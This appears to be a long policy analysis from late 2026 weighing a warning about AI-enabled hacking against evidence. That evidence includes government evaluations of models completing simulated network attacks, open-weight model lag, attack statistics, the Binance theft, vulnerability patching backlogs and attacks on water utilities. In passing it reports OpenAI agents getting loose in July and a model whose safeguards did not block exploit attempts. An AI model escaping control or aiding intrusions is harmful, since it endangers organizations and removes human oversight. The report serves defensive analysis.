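Several warnings about AI and hacking in the summer of 2026 used the word "months", but they did not all predict the same thing. The letter's signatories expect attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which six senior officials from the five countries signed on 22 June, uses the line "The timeline is not years, it is months" to describe the progress of frontier models. The agencies predicted that this progress would exceed the industry's expectations.

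The agencies could be right even if the signatories are wrong. A model that can break into a company's network harms the company only if someone uses it to break in or it gets loose, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The agencies gave no figures for attacks either. Most of their statement advises executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of these steps was new.

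### What to count

Testing the letter's forecast requires putting numbers on "widespread" and "sophisticated." It takes both the total number of attacks and the share that use AI, because the signatories predict a rise in AI-enabled attacks, which can happen even if the total stays flat. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI grows from 20% to 60%, AI-enabled attacks triple from 200 to 600.

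Sophistication is harder to measure. Reasonable signs of it include the use of previously unknown flaws, attacks in which software carries out many steps without a person, and success against well-defended targets. It is also useful to track the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, which is how long defenders have to patch, and the damage in money or in services shut down. The forecast mentions neither of these.

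The signatories set no date beyond "the coming months". A year is a generous reading of that phrase, so if they are right, the attacks should show up in the figures by August 2027.

### What models could do by August

The best public evidence on models' hacking abilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested them since 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgment for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

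In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Each of the six longest tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to measure the best models properly.

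AISI also uses simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second network that no model had solved before.

These networks have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A real intruder has to avoid defenders and alarms, so a high score shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected network once it is inside. AISI cautions that its results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems.

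Models have improved further since then. Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, whose release OpenAI had delayed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that could let an attacker run commands on servers with a widely used database. But it scored 52% on tasks that required evading defenses, barely above Sol's 51%, and did not break into any fully hardened target. This is somewhat reassuring for well-run companies, but the signatories worry more about hospitals and water utilities.

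### How far behind are the open models?

A forecast of attacks by criminals depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. Criminals can also steal access to a closed model or trick it into helping, but they risk being cut off.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested both kinds of model on the same 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks, then compared each open model with the closed model it matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

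Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If the same lag held, an open model would match it between August and November, which closely fits the letter's "coming months". But AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat the latest jumps, and a test in July suggested that they were still some way behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the institute and its US counterpart, compared Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, with the leading American ones. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack once in ten attempts.

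The gap was wider in writing exploits. The evaluators gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The best models ran their own code in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did, although its safeguards did not block its attempts. Its developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

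Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on these networks, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. An attacker scanning thousands of poorly protected organizations may need only a low success rate.

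All this makes the warning plausible and helps explain why officials and companies issued similar warnings within a few months of each other. AISI writes that the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international calls to act, so the Five Eyes statement and the letter probably rest in part on the same test results. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

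### Faster attacks, slow growth in numbers

The attack data available in August was less dramatic. CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, monitors its customers' computers for intruders. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* covers the year to 30 June 2026. One figure in the report seems to support the warning, and another seems to contradict it.

The supporting figure measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Between January and June 2026, CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit flaws that had a public proof of concept, and 88% of that exploitation took place within 48 hours of the proof of concept's release. The percentage covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it does not mean that attackers use 88% of all published exploits. In one case, someone published an exploit called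 CopyFail on 29 April, and a group that CrowdStrike links to Belarus used it against a Ukrainian government body the next day.

AI may not be the main reason for this speed. CrowdStrike writes that the pattern began before frontier AI was widely used to find vulnerabilities, although it expects AI to shorten the delay further. In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two groups that CrowdStrike links to China exploited React2Shell, a flaw in popular web software, within a day of its disclosure.

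The other figure, the number of intrusions, rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions in which a person was working inside the victim's network, but it now counts automated attacks too. If it added these only to the latest year, growth under the old definition was below 4%. If it recalculated both years, the 4% is sound but not strictly comparable with the earlier 27%.

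Attacks can speed up without becoming much more common because breaking in is only part of the work. A ransomware gang also has to explore the network, find data worth stealing, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment. Suppose a gang can handle 50 victims a year. If it starts using new exploits after one day instead of ten, it will still have about 50 victims, because its negotiators are no faster. But those victims may now include companies that patch within a week, which would have escaped the slower gang.

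Defenses also affect the number of recorded intrusions. An attempt that security software blocks at the start may never be counted as an intrusion, so attempts can rise sharply with little change in that number.

CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns and less into crude, high-volume ones such as guessing passwords. It maintains that the plateau does not mean less risk. Because CrowdStrike sells protection, it has an incentive to describe the risk as high whether attacks surge or level off, so its explanation needs separate support. The report offers some, since it found that intrusions beginning with a deceptive phone call doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. One group that used such calls went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Better patching would not stop these callers, because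 they trick an employee into granting access and don't need a software flaw.

Slow growth up to June is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast, because one would expect it while AI speeds up some steps and people still do the rest. If agents could do nearly all the work, as they did at Hugging Face, a gang could attack far more victims with the same staff, and the number of intrusions could rise quickly.

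### More malware, but does it work better?

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) comes from the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, another signatory that sells security. The researchers collected 405 pieces of malicious software with some connection to AI and found that only 12 had turned up on customers' computers. The company's products detected all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files companies had used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with the name of a popular AI product attached.

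In SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, the evidence for faster development comes mainly from FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe its makers wrote partly with AI. Its developers produced seven versions in six days in January 2025. Unit 42 found that AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran, so the usual detection methods still worked.

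The headline's claim about success has weaker support. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out and well before Mythos Preview. The researchers give no figure for ordinary malware, so readers can't tell whether 12 in 405 is low. They also searched by file fingerprint, which changes completely if an attacker alters even one character of the file. AI makes it easy to produce a new version for each victim, and a search for the original's fingerprint would miss all of these versions.

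*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that AI is not producing novel malware or exploits for unknown flaws at scale. But *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes a Google report that hackers had used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. Criminals can evidently do this already, but a few cases don't show that it is common.

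### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, two months after the letter, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is roughly three times the $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency that CSIS estimates North Korean operations took in all of 2025. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). For days afterward, the thieves moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where it had come from.

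The attack on Binance began in June, and the company published its first account of it on 3 November. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) and other reports describe how hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool to get into two software engineers' computers. On 20 October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools as a step toward reaching two more engineers' computers. They took the money nine days later. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026).

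Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The rest was familiar: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an account with excessive permissions. "None of it required a model," he said. If he is right, cheaper and more ordinary measures might have prevented the theft, such as running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine instead of a work computer.

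Segal's point is about what the attack required, and the attackers could have used AI without needing it. A recruiter's messages read much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. CrowdStrike reports that another North Korean group has built entire fake companies with AI-generated websites, so it would not be surprising if the attackers used AI to help with the Binance interview. Segal said there was no public information about what the fake employer had set up.

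The Binance theft counts as an AI-enabled attack under a broad definition, because an AI tool helped the hackers reach two computers. A stricter definition, covering only attacks that would have failed without AI, would probably exclude it. Whether the theft's $6.3 billion is counted could determine whether losses from AI-enabled attacks in late 2026 look enormous or modest.

The theft is poor evidence for the letter's forecast. The hackers began work in June, before the signatories issued their warning. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* notes that US authorities had already tied TraderTraitor to other large cryptocurrency thefts. One very profitable operation by an experienced state-backed group is little evidence of whether AI-enabled attacks are becoming more common. The theft does support the narrower point, which the signatories barely mention,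 that a company's own AI tools can give an intruder another way through its systems.

### Why counts of AI-enabled attacks disagree

Investigators usually cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. They find the script, the email or the stolen password, but seldom the attacker's conversation with a model. Some attacks leave clues, such as unusually tidy comments in the code, but an attacker can quickly delete these. Counts of AI-enabled attacks based on such clues therefore miss careful attackers, and will miss more as attackers learn to remove the clues.

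AI developers can see the conversations, but only on their own services. According to a summary by Tokenfeed, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in six months. That suggests more capable misuse, but it might also mean that Anthropic got better at catching serious offenders. The figures exclude anyone using an open model on their own machine.

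Counts of AI-related malware can depend more on how it is defined than on what attackers do. The security company Arctic Wolf counted over 22,000 files in the year to February 2026 that matched its rules for spotting AI-related malware, compared with Unit 42's 405 samples. The two companies evidently collected different things, so neither number is much use as an estimate of AI-enabled attacks.

In February CrowdStrike (2026) reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in 2025. As worded, the figure covers groups that use AI, so it may include intrusions in which such a group used a stolen password and no AI. It could also rise simply because CrowdStrike learns that another busy group has started using AI.

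CrowdStrike's August report also states that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many "detection leads" as people do. This figure is easy to misread because a lead is only a sign of something that may deserve a closer look. The company analyzes more than 14 million leads a day and sends its customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads. Many companies now run their own agents, which presumably trigger many leads while doing legitimate work.

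Even official-looking databases can mislead. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, attributes thefts of over $600 million to large-scale attacks that AI made possible. The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so a count of such entries would mostly measure how often journalists mention AI.

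Finally, the categories of attack techniques change from year to year. In April 2026 MITRE, which maintains a standard catalog of these techniques, replaced its broad category for evading defenses with two narrower ones. Anyone comparing evasion before and after that date must first re-sort the older cases.

### The position in December

Three months after the letter, the evidence for its warning is strongest on model capabilities. Models have kept improving at finding and exploiting flaws, and in July open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The Hugging Face breach had already shown what a capable model could do to a real company. It is reasonable to expect more sophisticated attacks from anyone who gets such models.

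The "far more widespread" part of the warning does not yet have comparable support. The main attack counts end too early to test it. CrowdStrike's ends in June 2026, Arctic Wolf's in February 2026 and Unit 42's in June 2025. CrowdStrike published its 2025 figures in February 2026, so its figures for autumn 2026 may not appear before early 2027. Some practitioners saw no great change earlier in the year. Andy Piazza, who leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, said that AI-assisted attacks had not yet reached a level that called for redesigning defenses. The Binance theft does not show whether attacks have become far more widespread.

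The following results would help to show whether the warning is right. They can be compared over time only if the organization doing the counting keeps the same definitions and adjusts for changes in the number of customers it monitors.

| What to count | Latest figure | Would support the warning | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Up about 4% in the year to June 2026 (CrowdStrike) | Growth well above the earlier 27% by mid-2027 | Growth still in single digits, with no rise in AI's share |
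| Share of attacks using AI | Too dependent on definitions to give one figure | A clear rise in a fixed sample of fully investigated cases | A flat share in the same sample |
| Sophistication | Mythos Preview finished an undefended 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI) | Repeated criminal attacks in which agents do most of the work against defended networks | Such attacks remain rare although capable open models are available |
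| Speed | 88% of observed exploitation within 48 hours of a public exploit (CrowdStrike) | The typical delay falls to a few hours, or attackers more often strike before a patch exists | The delay stays where it was in early 2026 |
| Damage | About $6.3 billion in the Binance theft | Losses rise across many victims, including small ones | The total depends on one or two huge thefts |
| Open-weight models | Step 17 of 32 on average for Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | An open model matches the 28.5 steps of the best US models in that test | No open model gets there by mid-2027 |

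The share of attacks using AI would be the most informative figure and is the hardest to get. Companies that investigate breaches could estimate it by reviewing the same number of cases every quarter, recording any evidence of AI and publishing the cases in which they could not tell whether attackers used it. A large number of uncertain cases would make the estimate less exact but would also show how much other counts leave out.

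## What every organization is asked to do

The signatories' list for every organization is six sentences long and doesn't say what order to do the work in. In practice it amounts to a routine: find out what the organization runs, look for weaknesses, rank them, fix or shield the worst, check that the fixes work, and set a higher standard for new software. Security teams followed some version of this routine long before AI. Most of the trouble now arises because AI has made weaknesses much easier to find but only somewhat easier to repair.

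OpenAI told staff in an internal security sprint to treat the work with the urgency that the letter's signatories ask of everyone. *The defender's window is closing*, which OpenAI published the week after the letter, describes how more than 250 people examined hundreds of systems during the sprint. OpenAI is making the sprint a permanent operation called a Defense Factory, in which AI agents look for flaws, test whether they are real and write fixes, while people review the most important changes.

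OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies, lays out a first attempt that takes six weeks. It advises leaders to pause lower-priority projects, pay for dedicated staff, and name an executive sponsor and a delivery lead. Those steps are concrete enough for a board to vote on. Few organizations can spare 250 people, but smaller ones also have far fewer systems to check.

### Knowing what to protect

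The routine starts with an inventory of machines, programs and the people responsible for each, because an organization won't patch a server it has forgotten about. It can finish the inventory before it repairs anything, or do both at once. Finishing the inventory first helps it rank the repairs better, but in a large company this can take months, and known vulnerabilities stay open in the meantime.

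OpenAI did both at once and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Its agents built the inventory by comparing cloud records, deployment settings and ownership records. Finding owners was slow at first because people had to track down the right team for each issue. Once the agents had the ownership records, teams accepted 90.6% of the issues routed to them.

A small organization can start with the systems outsiders can reach from the internet. Lionel Litty, head of security at Menlo Security, gave similar advice in Computer Weekly and added that companies should look at containment as well as software updates.

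### Finding flaws with cheap and expensive models

Ordinary scanners compare the software on a machine with a list of known flaws. They are cheap and fairly reliable, but they can't find unreported flaws. An AI model can find these by reading code or probing a running copy of the system, though it also raises false alarms. Most organizations mainly run other people's software, so a scanner covers most of what they can act on. AI review is most useful for code they wrote themselves.

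False alarms can use up the time that AI saves. Claude Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Digital Trends that the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overwhelmed by low-quality AI-generated reports.

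The best remedy is to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system before a person reviews it. In OpenAI's sprint, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5%. After this test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Findings the agents could not reproduce may still have been real, because some tests failed when the copy lacked a component of the real system. OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of flaws from these percentages.

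The signatories' advice to combine cheap and frontier models can save a lot of money. The AI Security Institute's long test runs cost about $85 each with Claude and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reviewing code is different work, but if it cost the same per run, a company with 1,000 code repositories would pay $85,000 to run Claude once on each. Running DeepSeek on all of them and Claude on the 50 most exposed would cost $5,440 ($1,190 plus $4,250).

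Checking the findings may cost more than running the model. Suppose the cheap runs produce 5,000 findings, and an engineer who costs $80 an hour needs half an hour to check each one, for a total of $200,000. If the expensive model produced half as many findings because it raised fewer false alarms, the company would save $100,000 in labor, more than the $85,000 cost of running Claude on everything. Cheap models make sense for broad coverage if software can filter out most of the false alarms, but much less sense if engineers have to check every one. Cheap models also miss more, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that an important system is safe.

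### Deciding what to fix first

Many organizations rank flaws by a standard severity score called CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. A high score means that a flaw could do a lot of damage, but not that attackers are using it or can reach the machine that has it.

CISA moved federal agencies to a different method on 10 June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to the security company Tenable, the directive ranks flaws by four factors: whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how serious the technical impact would be. The combinations make 16 tiers. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. Agencies must meet the deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, so there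 is no record yet of how well they comply.

The directive also lets agencies leave lower-risk flaws to regular patch cycles, which CISA's Chris Butera told reporters should free up time for the most urgent ones, according to Paubox. Three days is very fast by current standards. In a blog post that Paubox quotes, CISA cited Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

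The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts less weight on ranking flaws. SQ Magazine reported that on 1 May the centre warned of a "patch wave", a surge of software updates as AI finds more flaws. It also reissued its guidance, with "update by default" as one of five principles. With automatic updates, an organization doesn't have to judge each flaw, but a bad update may break something. That risk is usually worth taking for laptops and web browsers. Ranking and testing make more sense for a server that the whole business depends on, and CISA's four factors are useful there even though the directive does not bind private companies.

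AI models are not yet reliable enough to do the ranking alone. Garrity compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, too many to help anyone decide where to start, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an organization has found 10,000 flaws and can repair 250 a week. Attackers are already using 200 of them, or 2%. Each week that one of these 200 flaws stays open adds one "flaw-week" to the organization's exposure.

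If the staff make repairs in random order, they close about five of the 200 dangerous flaws a week and need 40 weeks to close them all. On average 100 are open during that time, so the total exposure is 4,000 flaw-weeks. If they fix the dangerous flaws first, they close them all in less than a week, and the exposure is 80 flaw-weeks. The staff do the same amount of work either way, but ranking cuts the exposure by 98%.

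Real rankings are incomplete. Suppose the organization recognizes only 160 of the 200 flaws because nobody has yet noticed attacks that use the other 40. Those 40 stay mixed in with the remaining findings, and the total rises to 864 flaw-weeks, nearly all of it from those 40.

Now suppose AI triples the findings to 30,000 while the staff still repair 250 a week.

| Findings | Flaws attackers use | Order of repairs | Exposure in flaw-weeks |
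|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | Random | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | Ranked, none missed | 80 |
| 10,000 | 200 | Ranked, 40 missed | 864 |
| 30,000 | 200 | Random | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 200 | Ranked, none missed | 80 |
| 30,000 | 200 | Ranked, 40 missed | 2,464 |
| 30,000 | 600 | Random | 36,000 |
| 30,000 | 600 | Ranked, none missed | 720 |

With a perfect ranking, the extra 20,000 findings do no harm unless attackers use some of them too. But exposure nearly triples if the ranking is imperfect, because the 40 missed flaws are now in a queue three times as long. Ranking 30,000 findings at ten minutes each also takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. An organization that buys an AI scanner without automating the ranking could therefore end up slower than before.

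The three-day deadline would also be hard to meet in this example. At 250 repairs a week, the staff would finish about 107 in three days. If all 200 dangerous flaws fell under CISA's strictest tier, the organization would have to move people from other work or shield the remaining 93 machines until it could patch them. The missed flaws are one reason to limit access and add layers of defense, which the signatories also ask for.

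### Fixing, shielding and checking

Installing the supplier's patch is usually the quickest repair. Replacing an old system costs more but can remove many flaws at once, including undiscovered ones. Removing a program that hardly anyone uses is cheaper than patching or replacing it. The signatories recommend compensating controls for machines that must keep running, such as a water plant's controllers.

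A patch can break the system, or it can appear to work but leave the weakness open. Organizations usually test for breakage by installing the patch on a few machines first. This delays the full repair, so it makes sense to wait days for a routine patch but perhaps only hours when attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's agents wrote all the patches in its sprint and tested them against running copies of the services. OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of the fixes, about one in 190, though this figure leaves out any damage that nobody noticed. An organization that cannot build running copies of its services should expect a higher rate.

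The second problem is that a fix can look finished on paper before it is running, which makes the delay easy to overlook. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some fixes its engineers had merged into the source code were not yet running on its machines. OpenAI expanded the checks but did not let software reopen cases automatically, because fixes still waiting for deployment would have looked like failures. The safest rule is to close a case only after someone has repeated the original attack on the live system, or on an exact copy of it, and confirmed that the attack fails.

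### How many AI-found flaws get fixed

Anthropic wrote in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited software security. Its own figures for open-source software support this. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
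|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number still waiting tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. The comparison is rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding many duplicate reports. Many reports are also recent, and a good patch takes time.

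Critics have used percentages much lower than 12%. Around the end of August, Garrity put the share fixed at 0.8% by dividing the 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger by all 26,153 findings. He could not explain why Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches at the time. The same calculation with the dashboard's November figures gives 1.7% of 37,966 findings. But no outside reviewer has examined most of those findings, which are still candidates, so the 12% figure is a better measure of how maintainers are coping. The lower figure reflects the large backlog of unsorted findings.

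Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it, so this rate does not necessarily contradict curl's experience. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about the lack of detail in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and suspected that something was wrong with the data. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, but it withholds the others until their disclosure periods end, so outsiders can check only part of the total.

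Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also help fix it or own the code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week working with 19 open-source projects, using OpenAI's models. They identified 51 issues, 19 of which were fixed by the time of the announcement. The payments company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in its own code in six days, according to OpenAI's playbook. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, CyberScoop reported, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A company can assign its own engineers to change its own code, whereas a volunteer maintainer may get dozens of reports from strangers, and some maintainers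 asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Does the defenders' window hold?

The argument for a defenders' window depends on a head start. OpenAI says defenders have two advantages: they can let agents read their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have equally good open-weight models. If a defender finds a flaw in January and attackers can't find it until May, the defender has four months. The head start helps only if the fix reaches running systems within that time.

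The open models' lag of four to seven months may not leave organizations enough time to fix flaws. The median full fix for a known exploited flaw took 43 days, but that is a poor guide to the 74% of such flaws that organizations had not fully fixed. At the November rate, most of the flaws Anthropic reported would still be open after seven months. The lag is also an average for attackers who rely on open models. A government with its own expert hackers may find the same flaw on the same day, or may have known about it for years.

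Organizations have little time to install a patch once it is published. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that attackers can quickly analyze an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack organizations that have not installed it. Once a working exploit is public, those organizations may have less than two days to install the patch, judging by CrowdStrike's figures. Patching an obscure flaw in a common program can leave slow organizations worse off for a while, because attackers who might not have found the flaw for years now know where to look. Defenders as a whole still gain if most of them install the patch quickly.

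The argument also assumes that attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. If a large program had tens of thousands of exploitable flaws and each side found a random hundred, fixing the defenders' hundred would hardly slow an attacker down. There is some evidence of overlap. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and he describes cases of several researchers reporting the same flaw. But this overlap is among honest researchers using similar tools, and nobody has published a comparable count for attackers.

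The head start is longest for a company like OpenAI that writes, runs and updates much of its own software, because it can fix a flaw in its own service before anyone outside knows about it. A hospital that waits for its suppliers' patches and installs them every three months gets very little from the head start. It would gain more from installing patches within days of their release than from an AI model that finds new flaws. OpenAI made a similar point on 3 September, writing that the goal was "not just to find more vulnerabilities, but to fix them faster".

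### New software and machine-checked proofs

The signatories want a higher standard for the software organizations buy and build, because repairing old flaws achieves less if new software adds more. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's cyber agency, advises larger organizations to get assurance from their commercial and open-source suppliers that those suppliers are ready for the patch wave. A buyer could ask how fast a supplier fixes serious flaws and put the answer in the contract.

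Code written by AI needs the same scrutiny, and its volume makes that hard. A model that builds a page for viewing invoices may leave out the check that an invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in. The page passes its tests and never crashes, but any customer can read the others' invoices. This is a logic bug, in which the program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely set off the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, so a company can start without an elaborate system. Having a person write down the rules first still helps, since a model that missed a rule when writing the code may miss it again when reviewing it.

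A stricter approach is formal verification, proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The obstacle used to be labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

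On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defenses are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

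The researchers began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, so the researchers turned each test into a claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote a proof of each claim, and a proof checker called Rocq verified it. The proofs covered 239 tests and came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a common library for reading structured documents.

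According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, compiled for the RISC-V chip design and running on a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other chips and so run a different compiled version. A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, so the invoice page would pass a no-crash proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing those well has become the hard part. They work for a firm that sells verification services, but the limits of the libraries' proofs support their point.

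Most organizations won't write such proofs themselves, but they could reasonably ask for them from suppliers of small, critical components that handle data from strangers, such as the code that opens email attachments. For everything else, they will benefit from Claude's repairs to libraries through ordinary updates, which each organization still has to install.

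## Protecting water systems, hospitals and other essential services

Many essential services cannot install an update as soon as it comes out. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, says manufacturers have to certify each fix for the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals in a water plant. He adds that the plant may have to shut down to install it, and that for some devices no fix exists.

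Much of this equipment is decades old, and few people look after it. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators and no capacity for a security team. The signatories single out critical infrastructure partly because its security teams have long lacked resources. Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, considers water systems more vulnerable than the power grid or the oil and gas industry because they don't face the same mandatory security requirements (interviewed in Williams, 2026, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*).

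Zonouz compares a PLC to a thermostat. In a water plant, it reads sensors for conditions such as pressure and chlorine, compares the readings with its program, and adjusts the equipment. For example, it starts a pump when the water in a tower falls below a set level and stops the pump when the tower is full. Many PLCs are at remote sites such as water towers and lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. They often report over a cellular modem so nobody has to drive out to read a gauge.

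An attack on a PLC can therefore leave operators unable to monitor the equipment, so they no longer know how full the tower is, or unable to control it, so the pump doesn't start.

### The July attacks on water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News (2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank while crews investigated. After workers took manual control of the pump, they restored the flow in a couple of hours.

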